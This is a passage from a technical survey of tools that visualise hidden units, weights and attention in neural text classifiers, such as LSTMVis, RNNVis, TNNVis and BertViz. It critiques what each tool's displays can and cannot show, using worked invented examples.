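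| Units switched off | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, Amazon | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Ten best-rated | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Ten middle | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Ten worst-rated | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |

For the convolutional models, switching off higher-rated units lowered the score more on both datasets. The Amazon result is more reliable, because the Yelp scores varied by about 0.04 between runs. The LSTM showed the same pattern on Amazon but not on Yelp, where switching off the best-rated units made almost no difference. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds did not describe the LSTM's units accurately. They also found that the LSTM's units duplicated one another. On Yelp, switching off 20 of its 30 units lowered the score by less than 0.05, so switching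 off ten would reveal little even with perfect labels.

Some workers thought that the word cloud labelling one restaurant-review filter was positive, but the filter's weight was 0.385 for "negative" and only 0.209 for "positive". The label was readable, but the classifier was using the filter for the wrong class. A tool can reveal this kind of fault only if it shows the outgoing weights next to the label.

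### Searching for similar hidden states with LSTMVis

The simplest display of a recurrent unit colours the text by the unit's activation at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* shows several examples. One unit's activation starts high on each new line and declines until the line ends, so it works as a length counter. Another unit stays on inside quotation marks for as many as 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters.

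Finding such units by eye takes patience. Loginova and Neumann's tool, described in *An Interactive Web-Interface for Visualizing the Inner Workings*, combines the coloured text with an automatic search for units in an LSTM that judges answers to questions. The user picks a property of words, such as being a noun or a question word, and the tool calculates its correlation with every unit and marks correlations above 0.5 in green. The search covers only properties that the user thought of in advance, and by default it uses only ten examples from the dataset.

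LSTMVis starts from a phrase and looks for the units that respond to it together. Strobelt and colleagues draw each unit as a line over the sentence, with the words along the horizontal axis and the activation as the height. They first tried a heatmap, but people read values less accurately from colour than from height. A heatmap also makes units in neighbouring rows look related, even though their order has no meaning.

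The user sets a threshold ℓ, which appears as a horizontal line across the plot, and drags the mouse over a range of words. The tool selects every unit whose activation stays at or above the threshold for the whole range:

*S*₁ = {units *c* with *h*ₜ,꜀ ≥ ℓ at every word *t* in the range}

For example, a hypothetical network with six units is given the text "it was not good but short". The user selects "not good", and the threshold is 0.3.

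| Unit | was | not | good | but | On throughout "not good"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | no |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 | no |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | no |

*S*₁ therefore contains units 1, 2 and 4. The user can narrow the selection by requiring the units to be off at the word before the range. This removes unit 2, which was already on at "was" and so may be unrelated to the phrase. Raising the threshold to 0.5 instead would leave only unit 1.

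The tool then searches the dataset for other passages that switch on the units in *S*₁, the set from the original selection. For each candidate passage, it forms *S*₂, the set of units that stay on throughout that passage. It ranks the candidates by the number of units that *S*₁ and *S*₂ share, breaking ties first in favour of the candidate with fewer extra units and then by passage length.

| Candidate | *S*₂ | Shared units | Extra units | Rank |
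|---|---|---|---|---|
| never funny | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| hardly a success | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| no plot | 1, 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| very good | 2, 3, 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The top passages all contain a negation, and "very good" ranks last even though it shares a word with the selected phrase. A user could reasonably guess that units 1, 2 and 4 together respond to negated praise. The real tool lists the 50 best matches and can colour their words by part of speech or another annotation, which makes a shared pattern easier to see.

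The rules have two side effects. First, because shared units count before extra ones, a passage that activated all six units would outrank "no plot", even though it would hardly be specific. Second, unit 5 can never be selected because its activations are negative. All four of its values have a magnitude of at least 0.5, however, and the unit could determine the label if its outgoing weight were large.

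Strobelt and colleagues first tested the tool on an artificial language of brackets and digits, where each digit gives the current depth of nesting, up to four. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. When they selected the start of a fourth-level bracket, several units switched on together, and the search returned other fourth-level passages of various lengths. Because the correct answer was known in advance, this shows that the search can find a real pattern when one exists.

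The second test used a network with 650 units per layer that predicts the next word of newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, even though they began with different words. Selecting a range that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues note that the tool can only suggest such a pattern, so they checked it separately. They computed *S*₁ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data and projected the sets onto a plane, where the two types formed separate groups. This is better evidence than a list of 50 matches, but it comes from a network that predicts words, and tracking grammar is less useful for classifying sentiment.

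The noun-phrase result depended on a set of units. In text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were much easier to interpret in a network for guitar chords, where one unit could stay active from the start of a standard progression until the progression resolved. This suggests that the well-known quotation-mark units are exceptions, and that labelling units one at a time will leave most of a recurrent text model unexplained.

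The line plot also becomes hard to read as a whole above about 500 units. Strobelt and colleagues tried to reduce the number of lines automatically, for example by combining units into fewer dimensions, but found the results harder to interpret because the lines were no longer connected to the data. Users must instead filter the lines by selecting a phrase, so they need an idea of what to look for before they start.

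### Average responses and co-clustering in RNNVis

RNNVis, which Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) describe in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, offers an overview that needs no starting phrase. It looks at how much each word changes the hidden state. If **h**ₜ is the hidden state after word *t*, the change is

Δ**h**ₜ = **h**ₜ − **h**ₜ₋₁

These changes have a direct connection to the label. The hidden state starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of all the changes. If the last layer multiplies the final hidden state by the weights **u** of a class, the logit (leaving out the bias) is

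**u** · **h**_T = **u** · Δ**h**₁ + **u** · Δ**h**₂ + … + **u** · Δ**h**_T

Each word adds its own term to the logit, but that term also depends on the earlier words. For example, a unit whose activation cannot exceed 1 may jump from 0 to 0.8 at the first "awful" in a review and then be able to rise only slightly at the second.

Ming and colleagues deal with this by averaging. The expected response to a word *w* is the average change over all *n* of its occurrences in the data:

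*s*(*w*) = (1/*n*) × (sum of Δ**h**ₜ over the positions *t* where the word is *w*)

The result is a list with one number per unit. If "not" occurs three times and changes a unit by −0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, the unit's expected response to "not" is the average, −0.3. The tool labels each unit with the words that have the largest expected responses, positive or negative. For an LSTM, the tool uses the cell state, which holds long-term information.

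A model with 600 units would still have 600 labels, so RNNVis sorts the units into groups. One can picture a table with a row for each word, a column for each unit and the expected responses in the cells. Co-clustering groups the rows and the columns at the same time, so that words end up with the units that respond to them:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
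| never | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| great | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| helpful | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In this invented table, "awful" and "never" are grouped with units 1 and 2, and "great" and "helpful" with units 3 and 4. RNNVis draws each group of words as a word cloud and each group of units as a "memory chip", a rectangle of small squares. The line between a cloud and a chip shows the average of the matching cells. That average is 0.45 for the first pair, 0.50 for the second, and 0 between the negative words and units 3 and 4. Orange means a positive value and blue a negative one. When the user clicks a word, the squares' colours show the units' expected responses to it.

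The average can hide a strong connection. If one unit in a chip responded to "awful" with +0.5 and another with −0.5, the line would disappear, although both units react strongly. Clicking the word would show both responses. Ming and colleagues found opposite signs within an LSTM that predicts newspaper text, where two units both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", one by rising and the other by falling.

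The same network had 200 units per layer and was not trained in grammar, yet its word clouds separated prepositions from modal verbs such as "would" and "should". When a plain recurrent network was compared with an LSTM, the plain network's squares had much stronger colours because it changed more of its hidden state at each word. This fits the common explanation that LSTMs remember more because their hidden state changes less.

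The sentiment case is the closest to ordinary text classification. Ming and colleagues took 20,000 short Yelp reviews and trained a network with 50 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. It labelled 88.6% of the test reviews correctly. An expert in language processing, who was also a co-author, asked for two clusters. One word cloud had negative words such as "never" and "not", and the other had positive words such as "love" and "awesome". But the display left out strong negative words that occurred in the reviews, such as "bad" and "worst".

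This made the expert suspect that the model handled negative reviews badly. The data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the classes by repeating negative reviews, a retrained model reached 91.9% on the test set. Its word clouds now included "rude", "worst" and "bad", and the responses to "worst" and "excellent" were nearly mirror images.

The case shows a plausible way for a visualisation to lead to a fix, though counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance faster. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. If the researchers balanced the data before setting aside the test reviews, the two scores come from different test sets, and copies of the same review could appear in both the training and test data.

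RNNVis has a second display for individual sentences, with a small bar chart at each word showing how much each group of units changed. The expert compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same clauses in the opposite order. At "though", the group linked to negative words changed much more in the first sentence. Ming and colleagues conclude that the network adjusts the sentiment of a word to its context. A simpler possible explanation is that the hidden state was already more negative when the network reached "though" in the second sentence, so it needed to change less.

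### What the two methods can and cannot show

The tools differ mainly in how they treat a word such as "though". RNNVis uses expected response, which gives the word one fixed label, averaged over every sentence in which it occurs, so the difference between the two restaurant reviews disappears. LSTMVis compares actual hidden states, so it can distinguish the two uses and find units that respond to a whole phrase. However, RNNVis can reveal that a group of words is missing, as with "bad" and "worst", whereas a user of LSTMVis would have had to think of those words first. RNNVis also accounts for negative activations, and its designers say it can display up to 2,000 units in 20 groups.

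Neither tool shows how much a unit contributes to the classifier's label. LSTMVis can list the model's top predictions under each word, but it does not trace them to particular units. The expected response is derived from a sum that includes the class weights **u**, but RNNVis omits these weights when it draws the responses. A unit can therefore have a clear label of its own and a strong colour even if its outgoing weight is close to zero.

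Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, feed the hidden state at every word to the last layer, as if the text ended there, and colour the word by the resulting prediction. In an LSTM for IMDB reviews, the prediction jumped to strongly positive at the name of an actress, before the review had expressed any opinion. Another review was negative but ended with praise for a different film, and the prediction switched to positive in the second half. The colour represents the prediction from the text so far and not the word's own contribution, so a neutral word after "wonderful" will look just as positive. The display also treats the hidden state as a whole, so it can't show which units caused a jump.

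Since these tools appeared, transformers have largely replaced convolutional and recurrent classifiers. The labelling methods do not depend on the older designs, but they take much more work with transformers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that the basic BERT model passes 768 features to its last layer. With ten people for each word cloud, their procedure would need 7,680 answers, compared with 300 for one of their own models. LSTMVis needs only one list of activations per word, which a transformer layer also provides, but it would have to plot 768 lines, many more than its designers found readable.

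## Showing the weights

The tools that label hidden units leave out the weights connecting those units to the classes, so a user can't tell which class a unit supports. TNNVis (Nie et al., 2018) draws these weights in the same diagram as the input text and the activations, and it remains the fullest example of a display combining all three.

The main demonstration uses a network that reads a single word letter by letter and assigns it one of 27 parts of speech. The input holds 27 characters, with blanks filling any unused places. Each character has an embedding of five numbers, which makes 135 input values. A convolutional layer with 75 filters produces 75 feature maps, and max-pooling keeps one value from each. These 75 values feed a hidden layer of 100 units, which feeds the 27 output units. Not counting the filters, the network has 75 × 100 + 100 × 27 = 10,200 weights.

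### The layout of TNNVis

The letters run down the left edge of the diagram, with their five embedding values beside them. A grid to the right has one column for each feature map and one row for each letter, so a coloured cell shows where in the word a filter responded. The pooled values sit below the grid, each under its own column, followed by the hidden layer and the classes. When the user points at a cell, TNNVis displays the filter's weights and, below them, the same weights multiplied by the embedding values they cover.

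This layout suits letters better than words. A 20-word sentence with 300-number embeddings would need 6,000 input values instead of 135.

TNNVis has two ways to draw the connections between the lower layers. A node-link diagram shows units as circles and connections as lines, so a path is easy to follow, but the lines overlap when there are thousands of them. A matrix has a row for each unit in one layer, a column for each unit in the next, and a coloured cell for each connection. The cells don't overlap, and a block of mostly one colour stands out, but following a path means jumping from one matrix to another. TNNVis shows the matrices of a small network by default. For a large network, the user requests them for a chosen pair of layers.

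The colour of a connection shows its edge contribution, which is the activation multiplied by the weight. Red means positive, blue means negative, and stronger colours mean larger values. An activation of 0.5 with a weight of −4 gives the same blue as an activation of 2 with a weight of −1, because both products are −2. A connection from an inactive unit has no colour, however large its weight. The drawing therefore shows the effect of the weights for this word. A tooltip lists the activation, the weight and their product separately.

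TNNVis gives the user three ways to reduce clutter. The user can set how many units to colour in a layer, and TNNVis colours those with the largest activations, greys out the others and hides their connections. Two thresholds hide connections whose contributions are close to zero. Clicking a unit hides everything except the connections into and out of it.

A query traces a hidden or output unit back to the letters. TNNVis first links each pooled value to the letter at the centre of the filter's winning position. It then follows the strongest connections from the chosen unit back to the pooled values and lists their letters. For the word "visualization", a query on a highly active output unit returned *v*, *a*, *t* and *n*. These results are hard to interpret because they reduce each filter to one letter, so a filter that responds to "ion" would appear as *o*. Accidental matches from max-pooling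 also affect the query.

### Averages, training steps and comparisons

TNNVis can also animate a set of inputs, feeding in one word at a time and showing the running average of activations and contributions. Nie and colleagues animated 100 correctly classified nouns on a fully connected version of the classifier and 100 correctly classified verbs on the convolutional version. Both displays fluctuated for the first 30 to 50 words and then settled. The experts who used the tool concluded that a common set of units handles each class and forms its "signature".

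The settling is weak evidence for this, because a running average settles almost regardless of what the network does. If *m*ₙ is the average after *n* words and *x*ₙ is the value for the newest word, then

*m*ₙ = *m*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − *m*ₙ₋₁) / *n*

The fiftieth word can move the average by only one fiftieth of the difference between its activation and the previous average, so the display would settle even for a random mixture of nouns, verbs and adverbs. The average also hides subgroups. If a unit has an activation of 1 for half of the nouns and 0 for the other half, the display settles at 0.5, a value that the unit never takes. Showing the share of words that activate each unit would better test whether the same units respond to every noun.

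Two other animations show the network during training. One shows how saved versions of the network from successive training steps process the same word. The other shows the gradients of the weights, which shrink overall as training proceeds and indicate which units are still changing.

In comparison mode, TNNVis subtracts one saved pattern from another and colours the differences across the whole network. ActiVis compares activations only in the part the user selects. Nie and colleagues compared the average noun with the average verb in the convolutional network. Many connections differed strongly between the pooled values and the hidden layer, but only a few did between the hidden layer and the classes. The experts inferred that the network forms a more concise representation in its later layers. They suggested that a network with many strongly active units near the output might benefit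 from more layers.

### Drawing a network with 1,200 filters

Nie and colleagues also tested TNNVis on a larger part-of-speech network with 1,200 filters and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The network's lower layers have about 2.2 million connections, too many to show on an ordinary screen or hold in a typical computer's memory.

TNNVis uses k-means clustering to sort the filters' feature maps into a chosen number of groups with similar activations. It draws one average column per group, and the user can expand any group to see its members. It can also merge the rows of neighbouring letters if their activations are similar enough.

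In the lower layers, TNNVis removes every unit with an activation of zero before it draws anything, which eliminated about 60% of the units and connections in the large network. Nie and colleagues argue that these units carry no information. The units add nothing to the next layer for the current word, but their incoming connections can still matter. If a unit receives +3 from one source and −5 from another, it is off because of the −5, which TNNVis hides. In the invented two-filter classifier, "very good film" scores higher than "not good film" because filter B is inactive.

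TNNVis can then merge neighbouring units if their activations are all above or all below the layer's average. This step depends on the order of the units, which is arbitrary because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts *d*! equivalent orders for a layer of *d* units, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. Two copies of the same network that store their units in different orders could therefore produce different summaries. Clustering by activation, which TNNVis uses for the filters, avoids this problem.

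For the word "scalability", the experts sorted the 1,200 feature maps into 12 groups. Most groups had strong activation at a single letter, which differed from group to group. One group, which contained most of the filters, had no strong activation. The other words they tried gave similar patterns. They concluded that each filter extracts features at one position in the word, and that 1,200 filters are probably more than the task needs.

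The conclusion about positions doesn't follow from the display. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so it responds wherever its pattern occurs. A filter for "ab" would respond at the fifth letter of "scalability" and at the first letter of "about". The conclusion about surplus filters is more plausible, although a filter that is off for one word may be essential for another. Settling this would require counting the filters that stay off across a whole test set, or training a smaller network and comparing its accuracy.

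### Negative weights and the "process of elimination"

In the fully connected version of the classifier, the matrix between the last hidden layer and the classes was mostly blue for every word the experts tried, including "visualizing", "computation" and "ideally". ReLU never produces a negative activation, so a blue cell there means a negative weight. The connections from the input to the first hidden layer were a mix of red and blue.

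The experts had expected the hidden units to collect evidence for a class. They now suggested that the units collect evidence against classes, so that the network finds the answer by a "process of elimination".

The sign of these weights can't establish this, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a hidden unit has activation *h*, and someone adds a constant *k* to its weight for every class. Each logit rises by *kh*, and the probability of class *c* becomes

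*e*^(*z*꜀ + *kh*) / (*e*^(*z*₁ + *kh*) + *e*^(*z*₂ + *kh*) + …)

The factor *e*^(*kh*) appears in every term and cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The following invented example has one hidden unit with an activation of 1, three classes and no biases.

| | Noun | Verb | Adverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Weights after adding 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Weights minus their average | 2 | 0 | −2 |
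| Probability in all three cases | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The original weights would give three blue cells, which suggest that the unit counts against every class. Adding 4 to each weight makes the unit seem to support nouns and, more weakly, verbs. Both descriptions fit the same classifier. Similarly, saying that filter B lowers the logit for "positive" by 2 is equivalent to saying that it raises the logit for "negative" by 2.

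Training provides a further clue. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that a unit's weights, summed over all classes, do not depend on the training data. The reason is easy to see for the usual classification loss. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight for class *c* is

*h* × (*p*꜀ − *y*꜀)

where *p*꜀ is the predicted probability and *y*꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the *y* values add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero. Each step of plain gradient descent raises some of the weights and lowers others by the same total amount. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. In that case the sum shrinks exponentially towards zero. Kunin and colleagues confirmed the predicted curves on the final layer of a large image classifier.

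If a unit's weights sum to nearly zero, a majority of negative weights is evidence against the unit working by eliminating classes. For example, a unit might have a weight of −0.2 for each of 25 classes and +2.5 for each of the other two. Almost all its cells would be blue, but its main effect would be to support two classes. A unit that eliminated two classes would have two large negative weights and 25 small positive ones, so its cells would be mostly red.

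This argument doesn't prove that the units in the part-of-speech classifier support classes. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, do not preserve the sum of a unit's weights, so the weights could all drift downwards together. This drift would not change the classifier's probabilities. To test the experts' idea, one should therefore subtract each unit's average weight first, then check whether the remaining weights with the largest absolute values are positive or negative.

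### Rescaling a hidden unit

The size of a weight can be as misleading as its sign. For any positive number *α*, ReLU(*αz*) = *α* ReLU(*z*). If a unit has incoming weights **w**, bias *b* and outgoing weights **u**, one can therefore make the replacement

(**w**, *b*, **u**) → (*α***w**, *αb*, **u**/*α*)

without changing the network's output, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. The unit's activation becomes *α* times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the difference.

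With *α* = 10, filter B would have incoming weights of 10 instead of 1, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of −0.2. For "not good film" its pooled value would be 10, because multiplying a whole feature map by 10 also multiplies its maximum by 10. Its contribution to the logit would still be 10 × (−0.2) = −2. But in a drawing that shows weight size as line thickness, the lines into the filter would be ten times as thick and the line to the label a tenth as thick.

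*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* notes that this freedom does not exist for the sigmoid and tanh functions. A tanh unit has a different ambiguity, according to Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Reversing the signs of all the unit's incoming and outgoing weights at once turns red lines blue and blue lines red without affecting the result.

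Rescaling also casts doubt on the comparison of nouns and verbs in TNNVis. Multiplying the incoming weights of all 100 hidden units by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 would make every contribution to the hidden layer ten times as large but leave the contributions to the classes unchanged. Rescaling could therefore enlarge or remove the contrast between many strong differences before the hidden layer and few after it without changing the classifier's output, so this contrast is not good evidence of a more concise representation.

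The scales that training produces are only partly random. Kunin and colleagues show that, with very small training steps and no weight decay, the squared size of a unit's incoming weights and bias minus the squared size of its outgoing weights stays constant. The random starting values set this constant, so a user can't learn anything about the text from it.

### Values that are safe to draw

A display should show quantities that stay the same when the classifier's behaviour does. To remove the effect of the softmax shift, one can subtract the average of a unit's weights across all *C* classes:

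centred weight for class *c* = *u*꜀ − (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*_C) / *C*

Adding a constant to every weight raises the average by the same constant, so the centred weights stay the same. Some software for studying transformers centres the weights when it loads a model.

Centred weights still depend on the scale of the unit. Rescaling a unit by *α* multiplies its activation by *α* and divides its weights by *α*, so multiplying each centred weight by the activation gives a centred edge contribution that does not depend on the unit's scale.

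| Value drawn | Adding a constant to a unit's class weights | Rescaling a ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight to a class | Sign and size can change | Only the size changes |
| Centred weight to a class | No change | Only the size changes |
| Edge contribution to a class | Sign and size can change | No change |
| Centred edge contribution to a class | No change | No change |
| Edge contribution to a hidden unit | No change | All contributions to that unit change by the same factor |

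TNNVis already multiplies weights by activations, so it would need only one more subtraction to make its output connections safe to compare. Connections into hidden units are harder to compare, because rescaling a hidden unit changes everything it receives by the same factor. A user can therefore compare two such connections only if they enter the same unit. A tool can make connections into different units comparable by multiplying each incoming contribution by the unit's centred outgoing weight for the class of interest. The product is the contribution along the whole path to that class, provided the unit is active and connects directly to the classes.

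When there are many classes, the average used for centring includes rare classes that were never likely for the text. If a user wants to know why the classifier chose "noun" over "verb", the difference between those two classes' contributions is easier to interpret than the centred values. The softmax shift doesn't affect this difference, because the constant cancels.

Even without the activation, centred weights can help show which classes a unit can support, as long as the user compares only that unit's weights. To compare units across a dataset, a tool can multiply each unit's centred weights by its average activation.

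### Picking a few weights from a large layer

Even safe values are useless if there are millions of them on the screen. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) therefore lets the user move down through three levels. The top level shows a family of related models, the next shows the layers of one model, and the lowest shows individual units and the weights between two layers. It is a general debugger for neural networks and has no special view for text.

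At the lowest level, iNNspector draws the *k* largest weights, and the user sets *k* with a slider. It keeps a unit if one of these weights connects to it or if its average activation is among the ten highest or ten lowest. The averages cover only the classes the user has selected, so the units shown can change with the selection. Colour shows each unit's average activation, from dark blue for the lowest to dark red for the highest. A separate table lists every unit's activation for every class.

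The slider makes a layer with thousands of units readable, but large weights are not necessarily important ones. Suppose one ReLU unit has an average activation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and another has an average activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The first contributes 0.3 on average and the second 1.0, yet a filter for the largest weight would keep only the first connection. The rule about extreme activations may restore the second unit, but not its line to the next layer. Ranking connections by average contribution would avoid this and would be just as easy to control with a slider.

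### Weights before and after fine-tuning

Another way to reduce the number of weights shown is to summarise how much a group of them changed. This is especially useful for transformer classifiers, which start from a pretrained model. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) describes a dashboard that compares BERT models for Arabic and English before and after fine-tuning. The models find names of people, places and organisations, so they label each token instead of the whole text.

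Each layer of these models has 12 attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. A head has three matrices of trained weights. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. For each head, DeformAr joins the three matrices into one long list and calculates the cosine similarity between the list before fine-tuning, **a**, and the list after it, **b**:

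similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The results form a heatmap of 12 layers by 12 heads. A second heatmap makes the same comparison for the attention weights that each head computes, averaged over all the test sentences. The thesis calls the trained matrices "attention weights" and the values computed from the text "attention scores", so its labels are easy to misread.

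The two heatmaps look very different. The trained matrices barely changed in either language, and their largest changes were mostly in the lowest layers. The computed attention weights changed little in the lower layers but clearly in the upper ones. In the English model, many heads in the top three layers had a similarity below 0.8, while the Arabic model had fewer.

Younes attributes the contrast to small changes accumulating across layers. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so slightly different weights in early layers can produce very different values in later ones. For one Arabic sentence, the input embeddings were almost identical before and after fine-tuning, but the similarity of some tokens' last-layer hidden states fell as low as 0.02.

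Cosine similarity can also make an important change look negligible. If a unit has 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 incoming activations, all either +1 or −1 at random, their weighted sum is typically about 32 in size. Changing every weight by 0.05 in the direction of its activation raises the sum by 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, but the similarity between the old and new weights is still about 0.999. A head may therefore behave differently even if the first heatmap shows a high similarity. Cosine similarity also ignores overall size, so doubling all of a head's weights would still give a similarity of exactly 1.

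Zhao and colleagues show that a matching transformation of the key matrix can cancel the effect of many transformations of the query matrix. Attention depends only on the product of the two, so the product is safer to draw than either matrix. This ambiguity is severe for two models trained separately, but less serious in DeformAr, where both versions of the model share the same starting point. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about ReLU networks, whose raw weights can differ through rescaling and reordering alone.

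A heatmap of changes shows the user where to look, but not what the changed weights do. Younes therefore examined the most affected head for one sentence in each language. In the Arabic sentence, most tokens now drew mainly on a marker at its end. In the English sentence, the tokens drew less on that marker and more on one another. Two sentences are too few to show a general difference between the languages.

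### Translating weights into words

Some researchers make weights readable by comparing them with the embeddings of words. In a transformer, the hidden state at each position has as many numbers as an embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. The incoming weights of a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each position separately, therefore form a list of the same length as an embedding. So do its outgoing weights. For such a list **v**, the score of word *t* with embedding **e**ₜ is

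score(*t*) = **v** · **e**ₜ

The tool calculates this for the whole vocabulary and displays the words with the highest scores. It doesn't need example texts, so it can examine a unit that no available text activates.

These scores are exact for a convolutional filter in the first layer, because its inputs are word embeddings. In the invented classifier, filter B's weights for the second word, (1, 0), score 1 for *good* and 0 for the other words. Deeper in a transformer, the method assumes that the hidden states still use the vocabulary's coordinates. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the method's primary limitation and recommends treating the results as approximations.

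*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea mainly on the language model GPT-2. The researchers found units whose incoming and outgoing weights both matched words on one topic, such as months or organs of the body. But they drew these examples from the roughly 5% of units whose two lists of 100 matching words, one for the incoming weights and one for the outgoing weights, overlapped by at least 15%, so a typical unit is probably less clear. In a broader check with 60 film reviews, they compared the words for a layer's most active units with the words for the layer's output hidden state. The lists overlapped more than for a randomly chosen hidden state, which suggests the projection captures something real.

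Their most relevant experiment for text classification used a smaller GPT-2 model with 12 layers. They fine-tuned its top three layers to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the original weights from the new ones and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. Many differences matched words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words suggest what the changed weights respond to, which a heatmap of the changes does not show. The sign of a difference was less informative, because often only the negated difference gave sentiment words.

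The pattern appeared in the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads and in the incoming weights of the feed-forward units. It did not appear in the weights that write the results back into the hidden state, which Dar and colleagues found curious. One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuned model no longer needs to predict words. Its new final layer converts the hidden state into class scores, so the upper layers can write a direction that separates positive from negative reviews but doesn't match any particular word.

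If so, a tool for classifiers should compare outgoing weights with the weights of the classes instead of the vocabulary. For a unit with outgoing weights **v**, the score

**v** · (**u**_positive − **u**_negative)

shows which of the two labels it favours. The subtraction makes the score immune to the softmax shift. The score describes only the unit's direct effect on the label, however. It leaves out anything that later layers do with the unit's output, as well as the normalisation that transformers apply to their hidden states, so it is most reliable in the last layer.

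The vocabulary can also serve as a common reference for separately trained models. Dar and colleagues took two BERT models that differed only in their random starting values and correlated the weights of each layer in one with those of each layer in the other. The raw weights showed no sensible pattern, but after projection onto the vocabulary, most layers matched the layer at the same depth in the other model. In a more demanding test, they used the embedding tables of two GPT-2 models, which share a vocabulary, to connect the lower layers of one to the fine-tuned top layers of the other without further training. Only three of 11 attempts produced a classifier clearly better than chance, with an accuracy of about 70% on IMDB.

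BERT classifiers are also difficult because the method requires a word-prediction layer that simply multiplies by the embeddings, and BERT's original layer doesn't work that way. BERT layers have been matched successfully, which suggests that projection can still work, but this doesn't show that the word list for any single unit is correct.

Because of these uncertainties, it makes sense to show projected words next to activating examples. In one baseline from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model is given a unit's 20 top activating examples and the words that best and worst match the unit's incoming weights, and is asked for a description of at most 50 words. The weights can reveal rare uses that are missing from the examples, and the examples can help identify words that never activate the unit in practice.

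## Following words through the layers of a transformer

The words that match a unit's weights are the same for every text, so a user who wants to know how a transformer labelled one sentence has to follow that sentence's hidden states from layer to layer. This is hard because attention mixes information from different positions. After one layer, the hidden state at *good* may contain information about *not*, and near the top it may contain information about every word in the text.

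### What a line between two words encodes

The most direct approach is to draw the attention weights. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that lists the tokens of a text in two columns and joins them with lines. A line means that the position on the left takes information from the one on the right. Its colour identifies the attention head, and its thickness shows the attention weight.

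A head computes these weights from two lists of numbers at each position, the query **q** and the key **k**, both of length *d*. The weight with which position *i* draws on position *j* is

*α*ᵢⱼ = *e*^(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / (sum of *e*^(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₘ / √*d*) over all positions *m*)

The weights from one position add up to 1. The head uses them to average a third list, the value **v**, so its output at position *i* is *α*ᵢ₁**v**₁ + *α*ᵢ₂**v**₂ + …

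BertViz draws the attention weights *α* but not the value vectors **v**, which Vig hoped to add later. The omission matters for a classifier. Suppose a model has one attention head, and the logit for "positive" depends only on what the marker token for the whole text receives from the words through attention. Multiplying a word's value vector by the class weights gives the logit that the word would produce if it received all the attention.

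| Word | Attention weight | Value times class weights | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.2 | −6 | −1.2 |
| good | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In this invented example the thickest line leads to *film*, which contributes nothing, and the thinnest leads to *not*, which decides the label.

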